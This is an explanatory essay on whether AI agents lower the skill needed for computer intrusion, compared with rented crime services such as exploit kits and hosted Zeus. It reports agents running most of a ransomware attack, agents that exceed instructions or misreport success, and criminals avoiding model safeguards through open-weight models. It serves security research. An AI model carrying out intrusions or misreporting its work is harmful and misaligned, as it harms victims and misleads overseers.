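# Do AI agents lower the skill needed for computer intrusion, as crime-as-a-service did?

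## What an intrusion requires, and what "skill floor" means

A computer intrusion is unauthorized entry into a computer system or network, along with whatever the intruder does once inside. People break in to spy, protest or show off, but a large share do it for money. Since the 2000s, criminals have been able to rent parts of the work from specialists, and police agencies say this has enabled intrusions by people who could not have carried them out alone. AI models that run commands and correct their own errors may be having a similar effect. Judging either claim requires knowing which parts of an intrusion are hard and what would count as making it easier.

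### From a way in to a payment

Much profit-seeking intrusion involves ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that only the holder of a key can read them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency (NCA) described the stages of such an attack in *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023). A simplified version has five stages.

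The attacker first finds a way in, such as a stolen password, a device missing a security fix, or an email that deceives an employee. According to the NCSC and NCA, most attackers collect access to systems in bulk and only then look for victims likely to pay.

Access to one employee's laptop is rarely worth much, so the attacker then gains wider permissions, moves to other machines, and creates a second entry point in case the victim closes the first. Next, the attacker copies confidential data, encrypts files, or does both, and often destroys the backups as well. When ransomware hit Ireland's Health Service Executive in May 2021, staff lost access to appointment data, and some surgeons went looking for patients who had already had their operations.

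The intrusion is now complete, but to make money from it the attacker still has to extort the victim, setting a sum and a deadline. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly assessment of online crime, reports that the pressure now comes less from locked files than from the threat to publish stolen ones, because businesses have become better at coping with lost data than with leaked data. Finally, the attacker has to collect the ransom in cryptocurrency, launder it and convert it into ordinary money. Most attacks never get this far, since only a small share of victims pay.

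### Four kinds of skill

Technique is knowing how to carry out a particular step, such as using a known flaw to enter a server. It need not include discovering the flaw. The NCSC and NCA point out that criminals have little reason to pay for undiscovered flaws while so many organisations leave old ones unfixed. In June 2023, about a tenth of the servers running one common business mail system still lacked a fix released that February.

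Troubleshooting is getting a step to work after it has failed. Real networks differ from the ones in the instructions. The software may be a different version, the password may have expired, or a security product may block the program. Troubleshooting skill was scarce enough to shape the criminal market. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how the sale of hard-to-use tools created a second trade in helping customers configure and run them, and how sellers then found it more profitable to offer the tool and the help together as a service.

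An intruder also needs judgement to decide what to do next when nothing has failed and several paths are open. This includes judging which reachable machines hold something valuable and whether the defenders have noticed. Some ransomware spreads by a fixed script and encrypts whatever it reaches. *The Malware as a Service ecosystem* (Patsakis, Arroyo and Casino, 2024) contrasts it with attacks steered by a person, who can seek out the most important systems and adapt while the defenders respond.

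Running a criminal business also takes non-technical skills. Patsakis and colleagues list accountants who read a victim's stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, negotiators who decrypt a few sample files to prove that the key works, recruiters, and money launderers. Hughes and colleagues call much of this work "boring" and say the difficulty of automating it is a key barrier to growth. Technical skill does not make up for a lack of business skill. The group behind the Conti ransomware temporarily disbanded in early 2022 after its leader apparently left with most of the money and the remaining members could not pay wages. The NCSC and NCA report that a cryptocurrency wallet associated with him held about $95 million.

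The skill floor is the least skill a person needs to have a real chance of completing an intrusion. It is much lower for a neglected server that nobody monitors than for a network with a security team on duty. An intrusion takes technique, troubleshooting and judgement, so help with technique alone may leave the floor almost unchanged. A beginner who has the right program but can't tell why it stopped working is still stuck. The floor does not include business skill, because the intrusion is over before the ransom demand goes out. Business skill can still be a bottleneck, a step that limits how many attacks succeed or make money, however easy the other steps become.

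### Buying the missing skill

Crime-as-a-service is a market in which specialists rent out or operate parts of a crime for customers. The NCSC and NCA note that a different person can perform each function in a ransomware attack and sell it to the next.

An exploit kit, one of the older products, is rented software that automatically attacks known flaws in website visitors' browsers and installs the customer's malware. Access brokers sell ways into networks. They often buy stolen passwords in bulk, check which ones work, estimate the size and wealth of the business behind each, and resell the best for thousands of dollars apiece.

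A ransomware affiliate carries out attacks with a ransomware group's software and shares the ransom with the group. The group often also provides a website for publishing stolen data and a channel for negotiation. The affiliate usually has to obtain access to the victim's network and use it, and therefore still needs either the skill to do that work or the money to buy some of it from others.

### Advice and delegation

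A chat assistant is an AI model that answers questions while the person carries out every step. An agent is an AI model that runs commands, reads the results and decides its next step toward a goal. The same model can serve as either, and the difference is largely in the software around it. Hughes and colleagues explain that in coding tools, the model's output can include a request for an action, such as reading or writing a file. The surrounding program carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, which produces its next request, and the cycle repeats.

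This loop matters most to a novice, a person without training or experience in computer security, when something goes wrong. With a chat assistant, the novice has to notice the failure, copy the error message into the chat, judge whether the suggested fix makes sense and carry it out, perhaps dozens of times a day. With an agent, the error message goes straight back to the model, so the novice doesn't need to understand it or even see it.

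Delegation means giving an agent a goal and leaving the steps to it, including the correction of errors. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied people who use agents for ordinary work and observed that they hand over decisions as well as labour. For example, a request to fix a piece of code does not specify how, so the agent decides. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation more strictly, also requiring the transfer of responsibility and accountability, clear roles and boundaries, and some basis for trust between the parties. A novice who types a one-sentence goal supplies very little of this and still risks arrest.

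Delegating work to an agent also requires supervising it, which takes skill of its own. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about ways agents fail, such as exceeding their instructions, misreporting what they had done and continuing without making progress. The users thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice, and those who had encountered a failure before rated it as easier to notice than those who had not. If that carries over to intrusions, a novice will have trouble telling whether an agent has succeeded or has wrongly reported success.

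### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"It is easier than ever to be a hacker" can mean that the skill floor fell, that more people attack, or that the average attacker is less skilled than before. The first meaning is about what people could do, while the other two are about the attacker population, the people who actually attempt intrusions.

Official writing often switches between these without notice. In their joint paper, the NCSC and NCA say that specialisation and easily used tools have "lowered barriers to entry", which is a claim about the floor. Elsewhere they describe a resulting increase in criminals adopting ransomware, which is a claim about numbers. They also say that many criminals are not experts in conducting attacks, which describes the mix of skills at one moment but does not show whether it has changed.

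An invented case shows how the claims differ. A forum has 100 members who live off online crime. Twenty break into companies, and the other 80 sell stolen card numbers. On a skill scale of 0 to 100, ten of the intruders rate 90, the other ten rate 70, and the card sellers all rate 30. At first, nobody below 70 has a real chance of completing an intrusion. Then somebody starts a service that lowers the skill required to 30.

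| What happens | Skill floor | People attempting intrusions | Their average skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the service | 70 | 20 | 80 |
| The service opens, and the card sellers stay with cards | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| The service opens, and 30 card sellers switch to intrusion | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| No service opens, and police arrest the ten best intruders | 70 | 10 | 70 |

The card sellers might keep selling cards because it pays well enough, because they don't know how to launder a ransom, or because they expect more police attention if they shut down a hospital. Whatever the reason, the floor has dropped by 40 points and the attacker population hasn't changed. The arrests, by contrast, make the population less skilled without changing the floor.

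Counting attacks doesn't settle the question either. If the original 20 intruders used the service to hit five times as many companies, incident reports would increase while the number of attackers stayed the same. The attacker population also includes people who try and fail. If some of the card sellers had already been trying, the service would let them succeed without adding to the number of attackers.

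Seen this way, two studies from 2026 look less contradictory. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, tested an agent running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models and drew a conclusion about what people without expertise could now do. Hughes and colleagues examined what people said and did on criminal forums and concluded that generative AI had not significantly reduced the skill barrier. Forum discussions are mainly evidence of adoption, and a capability can exist for some time before many criminals take it up. The discussions also give some evidence about the skill floor, because low-skilled members were finding AI coding tools less useful than ready-made scripts.

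### How researchers measure the help

Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with access to AI than without it. An uplift study measures this by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI and comparing their results. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), some organisations reserve the term for help with harmful acts, while OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another, with no human involved.

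Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND ran an uplift study between September 2025 and January 2026, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. They gave security challenges to 157 people of differing skill, half of whom had access to AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between the halves to the AI, provided that nobody in the group without it secretly uses a chatbot and that the model does not change during the study. The result holds for the models and participants tested, and models are improving so fast that it can go out of date before publication.

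Such studies often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Success is easy to score, and researchers can give the same challenge to a person, a person with a chat assistant, or an agent. But a test of an agent working alone measures the model's ability, and is evidence about the skill floor only if a novice could have started the agent and kept it on track.

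Even a hard challenge of this type usually tests one skill at a time. A practice network, or cyber range, is closer to a real intrusion. *Cyber Ranges*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines one as an interactive simulation of an organisation's network, systems, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a range with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to the takeover of a company's network. Estimates of how long such work would take a human expert are rough. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) gives 14 hours, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) gives 20.

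Researchers can also run an uplift study on a practice network. *Beyond Automation* (2026) recruited 40 people, matched them in pairs, and let one randomly chosen member of each pair use an agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours and an identical copy of the target network.

Practice networks have mostly lacked active defense. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) listed poor representation of defensive monitoring among the faults of capture-the-flag tests, and described ranges with defensive tools as part of the remedy. But the ranges AISI reported on in April 2026 still had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts, so an attack that would have alerted a real security team could still earn full marks.

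## Three answers and the points on which they part

Researchers, security companies and government agencies give three broad answers to the question of whether AI agents open computer intrusion to less skilled people. Some say that agents lower the skill needed at least as much as rented crime services did. Others say that technical skill had stopped being the main obstacle before AI. A third group says that agents mainly let people who already break into computers attack more targets in less time. Nearly everyone who gives one of these answers also accepts part of another.

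### Agents supply what a beginner lacks

The argument that AI agents lower the skill needed for intrusion begins with the "script kiddie", hacker slang for someone who attacks with programs that other people wrote. Sperisen and colleagues point out that such a person could not exploit even a known flaw until a more skilled programmer had prepared the code. An agent now writes and runs that code on request, and can repair it when it fails.

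RAND's researchers came to this view after their earlier results had suggested otherwise. Aguirre and colleagues had found that the chat assistants of 2025 gave mostly insignificant uplift. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to an agent, which solved them all. They concluded that unskilled novices could probably exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". But the agent also ran on newer models, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of delegation from that of a better model. The researchers acknowledge that they had to step in when a process hung, and that some non-technical people would find it daunting to install the agent. They also acknowledge that the targets were not actively defended and that AI may be strengthening defenders too.

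Michael Clark, who directs threat research at the security company Sysdig, bases his answer on a real attack in June 2026, in which an agent carried out most of a ransomware operation. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, he said the model decided what to do next, whereas attackers had previously scripted their attacks or used AI to speed up single steps. He said it "closed loops that used to require a skilled human". In his clearest example, the agent diagnosed and corrected a failed step in 31 seconds. He concluded that the skill floor for ransomware had "just dropped to whatever it costs to run an agent".

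Clark concludes that an attacker needs the money to run an agent rather than skill, much as with crime-as-a-service. His colleague Crystal Morin said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* that someone "with no ransomware skills whatsoever" could potentially run such an operation. But Clark also says that a person chose the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. The agent entered the main target with a password that did not come from the victim's own systems, which suggests that somebody had obtained it in an earlier break-in. A beginner would have to do these things or pay for them, so even this attack required more than the money to run the agent.

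Sysdig calls such an attacker an "agentic threat actor". Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER* quotes the company's definition, which is that the attack capability comes from an AI agent. An expert who delegates everything fits that definition as well as a beginner does.

The attack also failed as a way to make money. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios that the model may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and that the attack had not encrypted the data in a way that allowed recovery. Even if AI agents have lowered the skill needed for an intrusion, a beginner might complete one and earn nothing because they cannot collect the ransom or restore the files.

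By November 2026 the argument rested on more than one attack. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) describes free agent frameworks, software that organises one or more agents around a task. The user enters a target and an objective, and the agents make a plan, look for weaknesses, test possible ways in, share what they find and change tactics when something fails. The frameworks therefore include the troubleshooting that sellers of criminal tools once charged for. The FBI warned that one such framework lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). The FBI also counts nation-states among the framework's users, and government hackers need little help with the basics, so wide use of the framework is weak evidence that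 beginners are succeeding with it.

Sceptics object that agents are too unreliable and conspicuous for criminals to depend on. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) responds that phishing kits, ready-made packages for stealing passwords, were also unreliable at first but still made money at scale. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that autonomous attacks generate a lot of suspicious activity, but a thief may only need to take something valuable before the defenders react. The comparison with phishing is weaker for ransomware, because a failed phishing email does the sender almost no harm, while a clumsy step inside a company's network can alert the security team and end the attack.

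### Skill had stopped being the main obstacle

Hughes and colleagues agree that services reduced the technical skill that online crime required, to the point where some schemes ran on low-paid staff with almost none. But for that reason they expect little from AI. Ready-made scripts and services are plentiful, and sellers often give scripts away once they have become less effective. In the communities they studied, they argue, coding "was not a rate limiting step for scale and success".

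This view rests on a model of how a new kind of crime develops, which the researchers take from earlier work on the economics of cybercrime. Certain preconditions have to exist. Would-be criminals then have to get past barriers to entry, such as skill, and find a way to grow. Growth runs into bottlenecks and depends on defenders being absent or ineffective. Eventually the market becomes saturated because too many people are competing for the same victims or resources. If AI removes a barrier to entry, a newcomer may still get stuck at a later stage. In forum posts from 2026, the researchers repeatedly found people who announced that they had finished a piece of software with AI and then complained that they could not make money from it.

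They also doubt that laboratory results transfer to crime. Academics have demonstrated elaborate attacks, such as the Rowhammer attack on memory chips, that criminals hardly ever use. A criminal has to compare an agent with an old script that already works and may cost less. Newcomers join forums for company and status as much as for instruction, and a chat assistant offers neither company nor status. If AI had given unskilled members real help, the researchers would have expected others to sell tools and guides based on it, as happened with earlier innovations, but they found very little of this.

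The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* tells industry "don't panic yet". It argues that the more immediate danger is that companies will adopt poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could then attack with little effort or skill. That would also lower the skill needed for intrusion, but by making targets easier to break into.

The argument is strongest for the crimes common on these forums, such as advertising fraud, fake social media accounts and romance scams. It is less convincing for intrusion into a company's network, where a ransomware affiliate still has to gain access and then navigate the network.

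The researchers' findings on safeguards are also hard to reconcile with the idea that technical help is worth little to beginners. Hughes and colleagues report that restrictions in mainstream models have made it harder for beginners to use them for crime at scale. If the help were worth little, withholding it would not have made much difference. The low uptake they observed may therefore depend partly on safeguards, which people can avoid by running open-weight models, the kind that anyone can download and modify. In July 2026 Walton told Axios that hackers still preferred Claude and ChatGPT because open models needed a lot of expertise and computing power. Four months later Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Sabin that open-weight models were approaching the abilities of the best models and, combined with the free frameworks, were "really hitting organizations hard".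 The forum data end on 10 July 2026, before the framework in the FBI's warning came out in August.

### The Stand-Alone Complex and Vibercrime

Hughes and colleagues named two scenarios for how far AI might change the criminal economy. They present these as upper and lower bounds on the disruption, not as forecasts.

The upper bound is the Stand-Alone Complex, named after an animated series in which waves of crime seem to come from nowhere. In this scenario, agents do most of the work of a criminal group, and someone can sell the whole package on a forum as a source of passive income. People would still have work to do, because improvised tools break and police, technology companies and rival criminals respond. These groups would also compete with one another for infected machines, hosting and customers, which would limit how many could prosper.

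Vibercrime, the lower bound, is named after "vibe coding", which means producing software by describing it to a model. Skilled criminals become somewhat more productive but lose part of the gain to checking the model's code. Easier entry attracts more low-skilled people, who flood the market with fragile products they do not understand. Business models and market organisation stay largely the same.

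Even the milder scenario, which serves as the lower bound, therefore assumes easier entry. The researchers found no significant reduction in the skill barrier, so the forums had changed less in this respect than that scenario assumes. The researchers did see modest signs of both scenarios. Coding assistants had become ordinary working tools, as in Vibercrime, and people who run networks of fake accounts were automating their efforts to evade the platforms' detection systems, which partly resembles the Stand-Alone Complex.

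The researchers suggest that the upper bound, a Stand-Alone Complex, could make individual skill more prized again instead of simply lowering the skill needed. Hackers would then be admired for managing AI systems well rather than for writing attack code. Gangs in a box could transform the criminal economy and still leave beginners dependent on the people who build them.

### More scale and speed for people already in the trade

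An experienced intruder who starts using agents already has servers, contacts and a way to launder money, but lacks time. Agents can work on many targets around the clock. Sabin reports that one group used a free framework to target more than 200 organisations over 11 days in October 2026. According to Axios, hackers were becoming more comfortable fitting AI into their existing routines than trying to automate an attack from scratch. One lone hacker used familiar techniques to complete in 72 hours an attack that would normally have taken weeks.

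Experience may also help people use AI. In 2024, forum members studied by Hughes and colleagues argued that someone who does not understand code cannot tell which part is broken, or even ask a chat assistant for the right fix. That argument is weaker for agents that read their own errors, but the researchers still found many newcomers in 2026 complaining that they could get nothing useful from AI tools.

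Britain's NCSC gave an official version of this answer on 24 November 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September and credited agents with speed, persistence, exhaustive searching and low cost. The agency added that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that the tools the agents used gave the typical attacker "no new capability". But a beginner may gain abilities that the typical attacker already has. The NCSC also described the frameworks as "an uplift in capability", so its statement doesn't rule out that agents lower the skill needed for intrusion.

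Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, tied the danger more firmly to expertise. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*, he says the use of AI "by sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" is behind the growing risk that people will find and exploit flaws at scale. But he was talking about discovering flaws, which a beginner can leave to others.

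Amazon's account of a campaign in early 2026 only partly supports the scale-and-speed answer. Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) places the attacker's advantage in "AI-augmented efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill". The attacker reached hundreds of devices and moved on whenever a target was well defended. But Amazon rated the attacker's skill as low to medium, and thought a campaign of this size would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. In CRN's *AI Let 'Unsophisticated' Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*, Amazon's chief security officer describes a pattern of AI "lowering the barrier to entry". The attacker could not repair failed steps, which an agent is supposed to help with. Much of the AI's contribution seems to have been plans and programs for a person to use, so the campaign is better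 evidence about taking advice from AI than about delegating work to it.

Describing attackers as "already in the trade" can also obscure a change in the skill needed for intrusion. Conor Sherman, Sysdig's security chief, told Axios that attackers were now willing to pursue goals that "historically they might not have gone after". Someone who has sold stolen card numbers for ten years and now breaks into a company has experience of crime but not of intrusion. If agents made that move possible, they lowered the skill needed, even though nobody new took up crime.

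Anthropic's September 2026 threat report raises a similar difficulty. The company concluded that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. A political activist, a loose group of criminals and a state spy had each run campaigns that a year earlier "would have required many skilled operators and specialist knowledge". That description combines a gain in scale, from replacing many operators, with a possible drop in the minimum skill needed, from replacing specialist knowledge. Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show what most misuse looks like.

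### Five cruxes

The three answers can all be true at once. In the invented forum, agents might lower the necessary skill again, from 30 to 10. The card sellers might still keep selling cards, because a lack of skill was no longer what kept them from intrusion. The existing intruders might use agents to attack more companies.

Learning which effect matters most requires answering five narrower questions. Each is a crux, meaning its answer should change what a reasonable supporter of one of the views believes.

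| Crux | Finding that favours "agents lower the floor" | Finding that favours "skill was not the main obstacle" | Finding that favours "more scale and speed for people in the trade" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did rented services really bring in less skilled people? | Yes, but many others still lacked the skill to use them | Yes, and few people remained outside for lack of skill | Mostly not: the customers were already capable intruders |
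| Does an agent replace the same skills as a service? | It replaces them and adds troubleshooting and judgement | It replaces only what people could already get cheaply | It saves labour on steps that the user already understands |
| Can a beginner finish an intrusion without expert direction? | Yes, on realistic networks where beginners failed before | Yes, but beginners with ready-made tools do about as well | No: beginners stall where experts with the same agent succeed |
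| Do unskilled operators show up in cases and population data? | Newcomers carry out a growing share of successful intrusions | The number of attackers and their mix of skills barely change | Known or experienced attackers each carry out more attacks |
| Do the remaining obstacles cap growth? | No: newcomers get past them and successful attacks multiply | Yes: bottlenecks hold the total down however easy entry becomes | Only for newcomers: established groups take most of the growth |

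The history of rented services cannot show on its own whether agents lower the skill needed for intrusion. If exploit kits and affiliate schemes brought in many unskilled people, that would be a precedent for agents doing the same, but it would also have left agents less of the skill barrier to remove. The useful evidence is about people who wanted to break into systems but still could not do so even with these services available.

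Expert direction is easy to overlook because much of it can happen before the agent starts. An expert may have written the framework, picked a suitable target or supplied a working password, as somebody apparently did in the Sysdig case. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's effect on the security of critical infrastructure, finds that AI lowers the expertise an attacker needs, but that attackers still need access to the target, checks on the results and operational judgement. When researchers provide the access and the checks, their experiment leaves out part of what a beginner would face.

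Population data can also be read in more than one way. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Between the first and second halves of the year to March 2026, the share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent, and more people of low and middling skill were using models during live operations. This could mean that AI agents are lowering the skill needed for intrusion, or that people who already broke into systems with ready-made tools had switched to Claude. The paper acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise.

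Hughes and colleagues expect AI to be more useful for administration and logistics than for attack code, because legitimate businesses are putting so much effort into automating the same tasks. If agents become good at that work, they could also reduce obstacles such as laundering and negotiation, which now make easier entry matter less.

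## Exploit kits and other rented tools: who used them

Exploit kits were among the first intrusion tools that criminals could rent, so they offer an early test of whether rented services brought less skilled people into computer intrusion. Researchers studied the trade closely between 2010 and 2017, but most counted malicious websites, programs or advertisements, and hardly any counted customers.

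### From a program for sale to a running service

An exploit kit attack starts when someone visits a website, often a legitimate one that criminals have tampered with. The site redirects the browser through several other pages to a server that runs the kit. The kit checks which browser, plug-ins and operating system the visitor has, picks an attack to match, and installs the customer's malware if the attack works. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) cites screenshots from the control panel of Blackhole, the most popular kit at the time, showing a success rate of 9 to 14 percent of visitors.

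Developers at first sold kits like ordinary software. The customer paid once, installed the kit on a server and maintained it. A licence for a kit named Phoenix cost $400 in November 2009 and at least $2,200 by 2012. Keeping a kit running took constant work because security companies kept blocking the web addresses that hosted attacks. Grier and colleagues found that these addresses stayed in use for a median of two and a half hours.

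Blackhole's developer took over that work by renting out servers with the kit already installed. The developer registered the web addresses, updated the attacks and answered support questions. In 2012 the rent ranged from $50 for an hour to $500 for a month. Customers could also license the kit for about $1,500, according to the security researchers Dunham and Hartman.

Kit developers mostly sold packaging and maintenance, not original discoveries. Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013) describes an analysis of 18 attacks used by the 20 leading kits. In all 18, the crucial code came from work published by security researchers or from an earlier espionage campaign. But a customer who rented Blackhole did not have to find that code, understand it or know which browsers it worked on.

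The customer still had to supply the malware and bring visitors to the server, but could buy those visits from other specialists. One service paid website owners between 80 cents and $3 for every thousand visits, sent the visitors to a Blackhole server and charged its own customers for installing their malware.

Pay-per-install services also sold finished infections. A client paid and supplied a malicious program, and the provider installed it on thousands of computers. Many providers paid affiliates a commission to infect the computers by whatever method they liked. *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (Caballero, Grier and colleagues, 2011) reports prices of $100 to $180 per thousand computers in the countries most in demand, such as the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the least popular, mostly in Asia.

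The most complete package was for Zeus, a program that steals banking passwords. In 2009 a seller asked €3,500 for the software that builds a working copy. Zeus's source code leaked in 2011, which made selling the program unprofitable, according to *Crime is boring*. Sellers turned to subscriptions instead. In *Configuring Zeus*, Hutchings and Clayton quote an advertisement from soon after the leak for a hosted, configured copy that came with 1,000 infected computers.

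| What the customer bought | Price | What the customer still had to provide |
|---|---|---|
| A licence for a kit (Phoenix) | $400 in November 2009, at least $2,200 by 2012 | A server and its upkeep, visitors, malware and a way to make money |
| A rented server running a kit (Blackhole) | $50 for an hour to $500 for a month in 2012 | Visitors, malware and a way to make money |
| Pay-per-install | $7 to $180 per thousand computers around 2011 | Malware and a way to make money |
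| A hosted Zeus subscription | $250 including the first month, then $50 a month, soon after the 2011 leak | A way to make money |

### Counting programs and websites

For six months from August 2010, Caballero and colleagues collected malware from four pay-per-install services. They wrote software that imitated the services' download programs and received clients' malware without infecting anyone's computer. They collected more than a million downloads, which contained 9,153 distinct programs. Of the world's 20 most common malware families (groups of programs built from the same code), 12 used pay-per-install services.

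Some of the heaviest users were established criminal operations. The malware family that the researchers downloaded most often in August 2010 was Rustock, which was behind a well-known spam network. One service distributed it every day that month. Some affiliates also seemed to be experienced traders who bought infections from the same service they sold them to, apparently to profit from the difference in price.

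Clients usually also kept the technical job of disguising their malware from antivirus software, and they had to keep changing the disguise. The disguise changed every 11 days for the average malware family, and more than twice a day for one. Clients could buy software to do this, but they had to know that they needed it and keep using it.

In the spring of 2012, Grier and colleagues examined about 77,000 malicious web addresses, mostly supplied by Google, and ran the malware from them in a sealed laboratory network. They identified 32 malware families. The Blackhole exploit kit accounted for 29 percent of the addresses, and close to half of the websites that sent visitors to an attack led to a recognisable kit.

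The number of malware families an exploit kit installed is a poor guide to how many customers it had. Because Blackhole installed a wider variety of malware than any other kit, Grier and colleagues inferred that many different malware authors relied on it. But 92 percent of the websites leading to Incognito, the second most popular kit, installed a single family, SpyEye. Criminals could buy and customise SpyEye, so one large customer or dozens of small ones could have been responsible.

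### Counting sellers and sales

In *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) studied the trade from inside a Russian-language forum. He found 22 sellers who offered 89 exploits in 38 packages between 2010 and 2017. An exploit is a piece of code that attacks a known flaw. About three new sellers arrived each year, and he concluded that the market was gaining participants and products.

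However, that count covers sellers, and it is cumulative, so it rises with each new seller even if earlier ones have left. Most of the growth in products also came from exploits sold on their own, without a server or service, while the number of kits stayed roughly level. These standalone exploits cost about $3,000 per package on average and took more work to use than a kit.

Kits became cheaper to rent over the period, according to Allodi's estimates, though he had only six kits to go by. Three weeks' rent ranged from $150 to $2,000, and half of the kits rented for $400 or less. He suggests that low prices may have attracted "wannabe-criminals" and so led to more attacks. Consistent with this, exploits from cheaper packages were more likely to appear in the security company Symantec's records of large-scale attacks. But existing customers could have carried out the extra attacks, so the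 lower prices do not show that buyers were less skilled.

Getting into the forum was also difficult. After Russian authorities arrested a prominent member in 2013, the administrators began asking applicants to prove that they were already active on related hacking forums. Allodi needed about six months, and some Russian, to build a convincing identity. For a time, then, a complete beginner with $400 could not just sign up and rent a kit there, though the administrators later relaxed the rule.

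Anonymous online marketplaces were much easier to enter. In *Plug and Prey?*, van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) examined eight of them, from Silk Road to AlphaBay, using data from 2011 to 2017. They identified 13 components a criminal might want to buy for the most common kinds of profitable cybercrime, such as ransomware and banking fraud. They then trained a program to sort 44,000 listings and estimated sales from buyers' feedback.

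The researchers found no offers for three of the 13 components, including customer support. Exploits were for sale but brought in only about $17,600 over the whole period, while stolen card details, money laundering and other means of turning crime into cash brought in $7.9 million. They concluded that the sale of ready-made components was "a spottier phenomenon than previously assumed".

The FBI had estimated ransomware's profits in 2016 at more than $1 billion, and malware, infections and money laundering all seemed to be for sale. The researchers also reasoned that if buying these parts were enough, such profits should have attracted many newcomers, and trade in the parts should have grown rapidly. It grew, but not rapidly, so they inferred that some essential steps were still hard to buy. According to Computable, Van Wegberg's dissertation likewise found that aspiring criminals still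 faced considerable obstacles to obtaining ready-made products on these markets.

Newcomers may have shopped elsewhere, which weakens this argument. Van Wegberg and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous marketplaces are poorly suited to subscriptions, affiliate schemes and products in languages other than English. A rented kit is a subscription, and Allodi found Blackhole on the Russian-language forum. The $17,600 figure is good evidence that strangers rarely bought exploits on the anonymous markets, but weak evidence of how many people rented kits.

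### Zeus buyers who got stuck

Hutchings and Clayton studied the customers more directly. They searched an archive of about 120 criminal forums for discussions of how to configure Zeus, and found 65 posts on nine forums, written between November 2008 and October 2012. A Zeus user needed a configuration file that specified which websites to watch, what to steal and where to send it. Writing this file was easier than writing malware, but the researchers note that getting results still took skill and experience.

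Some buyers had little of either. One infected a friend's computer as a test, but it never appeared in the control panel. This user also could not find a file mentioned in the instructions, and asked for help on two forums within half an hour. A member who had helped before replied only to demand his share of an earlier deal. Another user asked whether some settings were correct, got no answer, worked it out alone and posted the solution the next day for other "newbies". After the source code leaked, a third user produced a copy that infected computers but did not report back, and proposed that members work together on it.

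All three had the program but needed help troubleshooting it. Sellers evidently expected this, since the advertisement for the hosted subscription promised a tutorial even though Zeus came already installed.

Inexperienced buyers were also easy to exploit. Forum members warned that free copies of Zeus could contain hidden back doors that let someone else take over the computers a user had infected. One member shared a list of targets that included a payment service popular with criminals on the forum, so a careless user could have accidentally stolen from other members.

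Buyers who lacked the skill to write a Zeus configuration file could copy one. An earlier analysis of 11,000 of these files had found that many overlapped heavily. Hutchings and Clayton set out to explain the overlap, and confirmed from forum posts that users shared, sold, traded and stole the files. A copied file was sometimes such a mess that one member advised starting again from scratch.

The posts cannot show how common failure was, because people who had no trouble had little reason to ask for help, and experienced criminals may have avoided forums or used private ones. Some members also deleted their questions once they had an answer. The study establishes that beginners were trying to use Zeus and that some of them needed more than the program to succeed.

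### Attacks that needed almost no skill

Denial-of-service-for-hire attracted a different sort of customer. The customer pays a website, known as a booter, to flood a chosen address with traffic until it stops responding. Nobody enters the target's systems, so this is not intrusion, but it is a useful comparison because the customer has so little left to do. Customers don't have to configure malware or attract visitors, and those who only want to knock a rival offline don't have to turn stolen data into money either.

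Van Wegberg and colleagues treat booters as a standard example of a true commodity, since one is much like another. They found that booters seemed to draw mostly ordinary consumers attacking other consumers, which matched the main finding of an earlier study of victims. Young people could also succeed as sellers. British police said one had made $385,000 from a booter.

Consumers, rather than criminal businesses, may also have been the buyers of remote-access tools, programs that let one person secretly control another's computer. Van Wegberg and colleagues mention a police operation that suggested this about one such tool. Using such a tool on someone else's computer without permission is intrusion. On the anonymous markets, the median listing cost about $5.

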